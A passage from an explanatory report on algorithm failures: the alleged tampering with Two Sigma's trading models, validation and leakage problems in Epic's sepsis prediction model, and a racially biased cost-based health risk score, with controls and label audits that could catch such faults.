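- By March 2019, Two Sigma employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the firm's models, according to the SEC (2025).
- In November 2021, one modeller began to change live models. He eventually changed 14.
- In June 2022, an employee overwrote model parameters by accident.
- In August 2023, the modeller's changes ended and Two Sigma suspended him.
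- In October 2023, Two Sigma told investors about the losses.
- In January 2025, the firm settled with the SEC.
- In September 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors brought separate cases against the modeller.

The accident in June 2022 showed that open access could damage a model even when nobody meant any harm. By then the modeller had been changing live models for about seven months. If Two Sigma had responded by comparing every live parameter with its approved value, it would probably have found his changes more than a year earlier. Knight missed a similar chance after its accident with the test data.

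It is unclear what exposed the changes. Our Town Downtown's *Feds Seek to Seize UES Condo from Chinese Whiz* reports a widespread belief that the trouble began with a social media post. In January 2023, an anonymous user of the Chinese site Xiaohongshu published a chart of his pay as a quantitative researcher, which had reached $23.5 million in 2022. The post went viral, and readers guessed that its author worked at Two Sigma. The firm suspended Wu seven months later. If the belief is correct, the post drew attention to Wu before any check on the models did, but a local newspaper's account of what people believe is weak evidence.

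Two Sigma repaid the affected funds and accounts $165 million during the SEC's investigation. It also agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting the SEC's findings. The SEC found that Two Sigma had breached its duty to its clients by failing to deal reasonably with known vulnerabilities in its models, and that its compliance and supervision had failed. The penalties also cover a separate breach of the SEC's rule protecting whistleblowers.

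### Why the gains were also a failure

According to the SEC's order, other clients gained more than $400 million. Two Sigma's earlier figures were slightly higher, at $450 million of gains and $170 million of losses. On either set of figures, clients as a group gained from the changes, and one could argue that the system did better than its designers had planned.

The simplified model shows why that argument fails. Suppose the bets on E and the bets on N are independent, and each typically gains or loses 1 percent of a fund in a month. The combination the firm approved would vary by √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 percent a month. With the overlap left in, it would vary by √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 percent. The overlap would turn a 1 percent gain from the bets on E into a 2 percent gain, and a 1 percent loss into a 2 percent loss. Whether a client gained or lost from this fault would depend on what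 the market did afterwards.

Clients who made money had still carried more risk than the firm had decided to take, so their gains did not show that the system was reliable. Nor did the $400 million that some clients made compensate those who lost $165 million, since the money belonged to different people.

A fault that produces gains is also harder to find, because managers investigate unexplained losses much more readily than unexplained profits. At Two Sigma, the apparent success led to higher pay for Wu. He said in a court filing that the firm paid him $2.8 million for 2021, and prosecutors put his 2022 pay at about $23 million. Zillow's unusually large profit in the spring of 2021 had likewise encouraged it to buy homes faster.

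### Which facts are in dispute?

The cases against Wu rest on allegations. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, states that every fact it describes should be treated as an allegation. The indictment alleges that Wu secretly changed his models after the firm had approved them, tested them on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and made further changes to hide the earlier ones once Two Sigma had found him out. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

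Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. In a December 2023 filing, he blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. He also blamed a long dispute between the firm's two founders. Two Sigma had told regulators in March 2023 that the dispute was affecting employees' ability to do important research and engineering projects. The dispute might help explain why the firm took so long to restrict access, although Wu had a strong motive to blame others because he faced such a large claim.

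The two sides disagree about Wu's intentions and who caused the losses, but they largely agree that the controls were weak, so the lesson for reliability doesn't depend on a verdict. If Wu is right that other researchers did the same, the problem was worse than the 14 models the SEC counted, because Two Sigma could not have been sure that any model in that database matched its approved version.

### Failing in minutes and failing over months

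Knight's fault lay dormant for seven years, longer than the access problem at Two Sigma went uncorrected. When it became active, senior staff saw that something was wrong as soon as the market opened, but the firm lost an average of about $10 million for each minute they spent looking for the cause. People usually need at least a few minutes to read an error message and agree on a response, so only an automatic control, either Knight's own order limit or a market-wide kill switch, could have kept the loss small after 9:30.

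At Two Sigma, a weekly check of the live parameters would have been quick enough, but the results gave nobody an obvious reason to look. Investment returns vary so much from month to month that they can hide a moderate fault for years. Suppose a fund's monthly return has a standard deviation of 2 percent, and a fault costs it an average of 0.2 percent a month. After n months, the uncertainty in the average return is 2/√n percent. It takes 400 months of data, or more than 33 years, for the fault's effect to be twice as large as that uncertainty.

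Other measurements would reveal such a fault sooner. The size of the monthly swings would change faster than the average return, though markets also become more or less volatile for ordinary reasons. A better test is to measure the correlation between the models' forecasts. If E and N vary by the same amount in the simplified example, the correlation between the new model and the old ones would jump from 0 to about 0.7 as soon as someone turned the setting off, so analysts would not need to wait for profits or losses.

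### What would have stopped each failure?

Several cheap controls would have prevented one of these failures but not the other.

| Control | Knight Capital | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment check on every server | Finds the missing code before trading starts | No effect, because the changes came after release |
| Least-privilege access | No effect, because the technician was doing his job | Prevents the changes |
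| Two-person review | Probably finds the missing code | Prevents the changes if the software enforces it |
| Reconciliation of live and approved versions | Finds the missing code before trading starts | Finds each change at the next comparison |
| Automatic loss or position limit | Stops the trading within a minute or so | Probably never triggers |

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted Knight's failure. That seems right, because the technician made an honest mistake that a colleague could have seen by looking at the eighth server. A second person is less useful against someone who wants to hide a change. If the indictment is correct about the misleading test data, a reviewer who relied on the modeller's results would have approved a bad model. To catch this, the reviewer has to run the test personally, on data the modeller did not choose.

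Least-privilege access means giving each employee only the access that the job requires. It would have been the most direct remedy at Two Sigma. But modellers need to experiment, and a firm that makes them wait for permission to change any setting may lose good ideas or good staff. The usual compromise is to let modellers edit a private copy freely, so they can try a new setting in minutes, while software keeps changes out of live trading until someone else approves them.

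Reconciliation is the only control in the table that would have caught both faults, and it requires no understanding of trading. A program calculates a short code, called a checksum, from the approved files and another from the files in use, then compares them. If anyone has changed a digit or forgotten to copy a file, the codes will almost certainly differ. Knight could have run this check across its eight servers on the evening of 31 July, and Two Sigma could have run it every night. The approved copy has to be kept where people who can edit the live system cannot reach it, because anyone who can change both copies can make them match.

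## The Epic Sepsis Model: a hospital alarm that missed most cases

When researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on their own patients, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using it. Comparing checksums would not have revealed the problem, because the hospitals were running the version its maker had released.

### Why hospitals wanted a sepsis alarm

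In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Antibiotics and fluids can save the patient if given early enough. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that sepsis causes 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and cites evidence that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent rise in mortality.

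The early signs of sepsis, such as a fever or a racing heart, have many other causes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that doctors can be sure of sepsis afterwards but often not while it is developing. The same article reports that about one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. Government agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, which gives managers their own reason to want an alarm.

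Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems used at the time of the Michigan study. It developed its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released the model in 2018. The inputs included age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medications such as antibiotics. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score, here from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the model is less likely to fit quirks of its training data. The software calculated a new score for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold that the hospital chose. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

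The model ran inside software that hospitals already used, so they did not have to connect a separate product to their records. Epic's information sheet reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The model was proprietary, and no large independent test appeared until 2021. Hospitals could have tested it on their own patients first, but health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing so, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

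### The Michigan study

The first large external validation was *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan's academic hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 percent. The researchers compared scores from before the onset of sepsis with patients' outcomes and found an AUC of 0.63 and poor calibration.

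At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was therefore 33 percent, and the positive predictive value was 843 out of 6,971, or 12 percent. Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Flagging the same number of hospital stays at random would have found about 463 cases, more than half as many as the model found.

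The figure of eight evaluations per case assumes that staff check each patient only once, at the first alert. But the score keeps changing during a stay and can cross the threshold repeatedly. Few wards could follow every alert, which would take 109 evaluations per case by the researchers' count, as Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports.

Some of the 843 correct alerts also came too late to be useful or gave doctors no new information. In 660 of those cases, the patient received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert could have helped the other 183 patients most, because they had not. Across all patients, the model raised about 38 alerts for each of these 183.

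### Why Epic's figure was higher

Epic had trained the model to predict which patients hospitals would bill for sepsis. Billing practice varies between hospitals and departments, and a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed may have no sepsis code. Epic also set the start of each case at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh said this amounted to predicting which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when, although clinicians are known to miss some.

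Michigan used a definition closer to those of the government agencies that monitor sepsis. A diagnosis code still counted, but only if the patient's record also showed two signs of inflammation and a failing organ within six hours of each other. Patients could also qualify by meeting the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

Singh conceded that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, because the two sides define sepsis and its starting time differently. A 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, summarised by Dutta and colleagues, supports him. It defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and obtained an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Epic's figure was probably right by its own definition but of little use on a ward, where a hospital wants to know whether the alarm will find sick patients before its staff do.

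### Leakage from clinicians' orders

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information about the outcome that would not be available when a prediction is useful. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the record, and at a quarter past two the model's score rises above the threshold. At three o'clock the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that counts every score before three o'clock credits the model with a 45-minute warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis first.

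Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance came from such cases in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They evaluated the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9 percent of which involved sepsis. Each time, they stopped counting its scores at an earlier point. The strictest evaluation stopped at the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, which was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Lactate builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen.

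| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. The positive predictive value was 5 percent in a population where 4.9 percent had sepsis, so patients who triggered an alert were barely more likely to have it than patients picked at random. The 2021 study had excluded scores after the onset of sepsis, but that wasn't strict enough, because in 85 percent of sepsis cases clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

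A shortage of data explains part of the fall. At the time of the first such order, a typical record of a patient with sepsis held 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate this effect from leakage, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model's drop of 0.09 is due to predicting earlier, leakage accounts for roughly the remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's drop.

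The method may also have understated both models' performance. It used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, while patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. If scores for patients without sepsis counted until discharge, those patients had much more time to produce a misleadingly high score. The study therefore leaves some doubt about whether the model was worse than chance, but it gives little reason to think that the model identified sepsis before doctors did.

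Leaving out scores after blood cultures lowered the AUC to 0.53, a larger effect than leaving out scores after antibiotics, even though the model took antibiotics as an input. Doctors order blood cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, and anything in the record that results from that suspicion can reveal it. In a news release quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said she suspected that some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicions, "perhaps unintentionally". Such data can make a model very accurate but reach the record too late to help anyone start treatment sooner, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

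### The same model in different hospitals

*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, by Malcom, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University wanted to explain why the model's reported results varied so much. They found that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very ill, which would make the alarm less reliable in the hospitals that need it most.

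Each hospital's result is precise because it is based on many encounters, but the comparison between hospitals includes only nine hospitals. Large hospitals that treat many cancer patients also tend to have more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses, so nine hospitals are too few to show which factor matters.

The model also did badly in some emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The model found 14.7 percent of sepsis cases, and 7.6 percent of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes, so the model gave no advance notice in at least half of the cases it found.

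Results can also change within one hospital. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, distribution shift could explain the increase, since the virus changed the mix of patients. The alerts could also have been accurate, because more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Even accurate alerts are disruptive when a ward has no staff to answer them.

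### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning a hospital should do first. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and recommended a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. It also said customers had "complete transparency" into the model.

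The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's operations committee had chosen it for the hospital's own alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but pushed sensitivity below 33 percent. Changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC, though retraining the model on local data might have helped.

Epic had a better argument about the 183 patients who did not receive timely antibiotics. It said the model was meant to find hard-to-recognise patients whom staff might otherwise miss, and the study showed that it would have flagged these 183. Making 38 checks to find each such patient might be acceptable for a rapid response team with time to spare, but would be hard to justify for a nurse with a full ward.

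After the 2024 study, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the model. Cull and colleagues, for example, found 44 percent lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. But they compared patients from before and after the change and identified them by billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues warn that staff may have become better at spotting mild cases.

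For example, suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients a year, of whom 20 die. It then starts a campaign against sepsis, and staff record another 50 patients with milder sepsis whom they would previously have missed, of whom 2 die. The recorded death rate falls from 20 percent to 22 out of 150, or about 15 percent, even if the campaign saves nobody. Burgin and colleagues found that patients did not get antibiotics any sooner with the model, which fits the 2024 finding on leakage.

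### The revised model

Epic released a second version of the model in November 2022 and changed several of the features that critics had blamed. The new version combines many decision trees instead of using one set of weights. Hospitals train it on their own records before using it, and it no longer learns from billing codes. It is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires signs of organ dysfunction close in time to a suspected infection. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

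Wong and colleagues tested both versions on the same 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The lead author had also led the 2021 study. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the sites, the researchers set the new model's threshold at each one so that it found 60 percent of cases:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Correct alerts |
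|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If a hospital copied its threshold from another, its alarm could perform very differently. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

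The revised model also held up much better when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians' first orders. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, and its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours for the cases it found. Dutta and colleagues found no loss when they counted only scores before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, at least under the definition the model had learned. Counting only scores before the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, but a separate measure of the alerts' precision improved, so the drop is hard to interpret.

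Sepsis-3 can make a false alert count as correct, because it treats a patient as having a suspected infection only after a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and if the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the case then counts as sepsis. Staff at the four health systems saw the alerts during the study. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the results, though sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived.

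The study by Dutta and colleagues avoids this difficulty. They ran the model for nearly six months in 2024 on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, without showing staff the scores. The AUC was still 0.89, so the improvement is unlikely to come from alerts that led staff to order the cultures and antibiotics later used to identify sepsis. But both studies leave out the patients an alarm could help most, those whose sepsis never led to cultures and antibiotics.

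The jump from 0.63 in 2021 to 0.89 exaggerates the progress. In the later study, 68 percent of the encounters were emergency patients who went home without a hospital stay. Many had minor complaints, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. The 2021 study covered only hospital stays. For patients admitted through the emergency department, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.75. The results also depended on the definition of sepsis. Across all patients, the AUC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare, the federal insurance programme, uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under the CDC's. Better evidence of progress comes from the two studies that tested both versions on the same patients. One is the four-system study. In the other, which took place in MetroHealth's emergency department in 2025, Currey and Tarabichi found AUCs of 0.77 for the original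 and 0.90 for the revision.

### Most alerts are still false

In the silent test, the model found 82 percent of sepsis cases and flagged 21 percent of all encounters at the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms. Only 11 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would check almost nine patients for each case found. That is about as many as in the 2021 study, but they would find a far larger share of the cases. However, no threshold made most of the alerts correct.

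The alert burden looks heavier when every score is counted separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint on the revised model, compares counting only each patient's highest score with counting every score. When only the highest score counted, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5 percent of alerts were correct. When every score counted, the AUC was 0.62 and 4 percent of alerts were correct, or about 24 false alerts for each true one. A nurse answers alerts as they arrive, without knowing which score will be the patient's highest. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

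The revised model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. The four-system study left out patients who developed sepsis in that time, and at Michigan they made up 30 percent of sepsis cases. A model that finds 60 percent of the remaining cases finds about 42 percent of all cases.

The value of a few hours' warning depends on when doctors would have acted without it. In the silent test, the median warning came 3.4 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The survey probably overstates how early they would act, because they had fewer distractions than a doctor on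 a night shift. Even so, a model can give a warning several hours before the Sepsis-3 onset and still be later than a careful doctor.

### TREWS and the evidence on deaths

None of these tests of the revised model measured whether patients lived longer. Better evidence on survival exists for a different system, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) from Johns Hopkins University. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) notes that most of the favourable studies of sepsis algorithms had used old records, whereas Adams and colleagues followed TREWS in live use at five hospitals for two years.

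TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, according to HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients*. The analysis covered 6,877 sepsis patients whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics, so it got no credit for cases already under treatment. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7 percent, which implies a fall from roughly 17.6 to 14.3 percent. For patients the system also marked as high risk, the reduction was 4.5 points, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly also had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours earlier, according to the AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*.

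Every patient in this comparison had an alert, and the study compared quick responses with slow ones, so it could not show how many patients would have died without TREWS. The researchers also did not assign response times at random. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* explains that a slow response may be a sign of an overworked team whose patients would have done worse anyway. Clinicians may also confirm the clearest cases fastest, which could lead the study to understate the benefit if those patients are the sickest, or overstate it if they are the easiest to treat. Adams and colleagues adjusted for as many such differences as they could and described the result as an association. Several of them had financial ties to Bayesian Health, a company that sells clinical AI software.

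This is stronger evidence than a good AUC because it links the use of an alarm to earlier antibiotics and fewer deaths in working hospitals. A randomised trial would be stronger still, because researchers would randomly choose which patients' alerts the staff could see, spreading busy wards and difficult cases evenly across both groups.

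## A health risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Large health systems across the United States used a risk score to find patients who needed extra help, but the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Its predictions were accurate, yet a Black patient was typically much sicker than a white patient with the same score. Cost was a poor choice of label, as were the billing codes used to train Epic's first sepsis model.

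### Why predict cost?

Many US health systems run care-management programmes for patients with complex illnesses, who may get help from a dedicated nurse, extra appointments with their usual doctor and better-coordinated treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year.

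Ideally the score would rank patients by how much they would benefit from the programme. This is hard to learn from records, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so developers try to predict need.

No database records how much care a patient needs, but insurance claims record what each patient's care cost. Cost is a single number, available for every insured patient, and it is usually higher for sick people than for healthy ones. The programmes also aim partly to save money, so looking for patients who will be expensive seems sensible. Predicting cost was standard across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

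### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had an unusual amount of information about a commercial product, including its inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict and what later happened to the patients. Their paper does not name the product, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified the developer as Optum, and Government Technology identified the software as Impact Pro, sold by Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group.

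The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

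At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Diagnoses depend partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so the researchers also compared test results. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. The researchers estimated from earlier medical studies that the gap in blood pressure implied a 7.6 percent difference in mortality, and the gap in blood sugar implied a 30 percent difference.

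The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, they replaced a white patient above it with a Black patient below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and stopped when the two patients being compared were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real algorithm would probably not achieve this, because the simulation used the patients' actual health in the year that the algorithm had to predict.

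Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample and received 17.7 percent of the automatic places, but they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients. A check that ignored this difference in health and compared only the two percentages would have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

### Two patients with the same illnesses

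Suppose two patients, Alice and Ruth, have equally severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. Full treatment would cost $12,000 a year for each. Alice gets all of it. Ruth has the same insurance, but she works hourly shifts and lives two bus rides from the clinic, so she misses appointments and gets only $9,000 worth of treatment.

The algorithm predicts costs of $12,000 for Alice and $9,000 for Ruth, and the next year's bills match both predictions exactly. If the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, Alice gets a nurse and Ruth does not, even though Ruth is the one going without treatment.

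A patient with Alice's access to care qualifies once the treatment she needs would cost $10,000. A patient with Ruth's access gets only three-quarters of the treatment she needs, so she doesn't qualify until the treatment she needs would cost $10,000 / 0.75, or about $13,300. She has to need a third more care to get the same score. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't help, because Ruth's claims already reflect her lower spending. A more accurate cost model would only predict that lower spending more closely.

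In the study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for specialist visits and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Possible reasons include difficulty with transport and childcare, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The paper cites a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned to a Black doctor. The study itself did not measure how much each cause contributed.

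### Why accuracy tests did not find the fault

The algorithm would have passed an ordinary test for racial bias, because its cost predictions were well calibrated for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

This test compares predictions with costs, which the model was also trained to predict, so it cannot show that cost was the wrong target. In safety checking, this is called a common-cause failure. Validation at another hospital would have had the same weakness if that hospital also compared predictions with costs.

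The doctors who reviewed patients corrected little of the bias, although they were a more independent check because they could see medical records as well as scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent. Doctors did not fully control enrolment, which also depended on factors such as where a patient received care. A doctor considering one patient at a time also cannot easily see that another patient with the same score is healthier.

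### Changing the label

To measure the effect of the label, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3 percent of a group whose data was not used for training.

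| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected. That group also had about 40 percent more of the chronic conditions. It accounted for a smaller share of total costs, but almost the same share of avoidable costs. Care-management programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, so a health system that made this change would have lost very little of the savings it hoped for.

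Counting chronic conditions is still an imperfect way to choose patients, because someone with six well-managed conditions may benefit less from a nurse than someone with two neglected ones. None of the three labels measures benefit directly, and choosing among them requires a judgement about what the programme is for.

The researchers contacted the developer after finishing their analysis, and the developer repeated the analysis on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients, which is good evidence that the problem was not limited to one hospital. The researchers and the developer then replaced the cost label with one that combined health and cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent. That figure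 comes from a test of the revised model, so it does not measure how many more Black patients got help afterwards.

### What a label audit does

A label audit compares the thing an algorithm predicts with the thing its users need to know. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, call these the actual target and the ideal target. The audit has four main steps:

1. Ask what decision the score informs, and write down what an ideal score would measure. For a care-management programme, this is the need for care that extra help could improve.
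2. Find out exactly which variable the algorithm predicts. This can take some persistence. In the playbook's example, the head of the team using the software says only that it predicts "risk", and the auditor has to learn from the developer's promotional material that it predicts cost.
3. Group patients by score, and plot the average of the ideal target separately for each population of interest, such as Black and white patients. If one group is sicker at the same score, the algorithm sets a higher bar for that group.
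4. Retrain the model on a label closer to the ideal target, or stop using it if no suitable label exists.

The comparison needs only the scores and some independent information about patients' health. As Brookings points out, an auditor does not have to see inside the algorithm, so a developer can keep its trade secrets. A hospital can therefore audit a product it has bought. If it has no records of patients' race, it can estimate a group's racial make-up from surnames and addresses, though these estimates are less reliable for individuals.

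The result depends on how well the auditor measures health. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have fewer diagnoses as well as lower costs, so an audit that counts diagnoses probably understates the gap. Blood tests help, but only patients who come in have them. The playbook recommends repeating the comparison with several measures.

Ordinary accuracy tests can still catch a tool that measures the right thing but does so less accurately for some groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, are less accurate for Black patients. Comparing their readings with true oxygen levels in each group would reveal this. With the cost score, an auditor first has to notice that the predictions should be tested against illness rather than cost.

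Cost is one of several questionable labels in health care. A common emergency triage system rates patients partly by the resources they are expected to use, which vary with race and insurance. Models that predict missed appointments may treat someone who had no transport the same as someone who chose not to come. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues found that badly chosen labels cause bias far more often than unrepresentative training data does. Their evidence comes from organisations they worked with, which may not be typical.

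Later research has made label audits easier to carry out, but has not produced a standard test. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that researchers still have no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use are biased. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on three possible labels, which were total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. It reports that the method could identify the least biased label from a sample of only 1,024 patients. Someone still has to propose the labels for the method to compare.

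### The developer's reply

According to Government Technology, UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost". Optum also stressed the cost forecast was one part of a product with other features, such as identifying gaps in patients' care.

The claim about accuracy is correct, and it would be a good defence if hospitals had used the score only to plan budgets. But according to Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs so that hospitals could direct help to patients. The hospitals share responsibility, because they could have asked what the score predicted and compared it with their own records.

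New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day after the study became public. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they called on the company to either show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

### US rules in 2026

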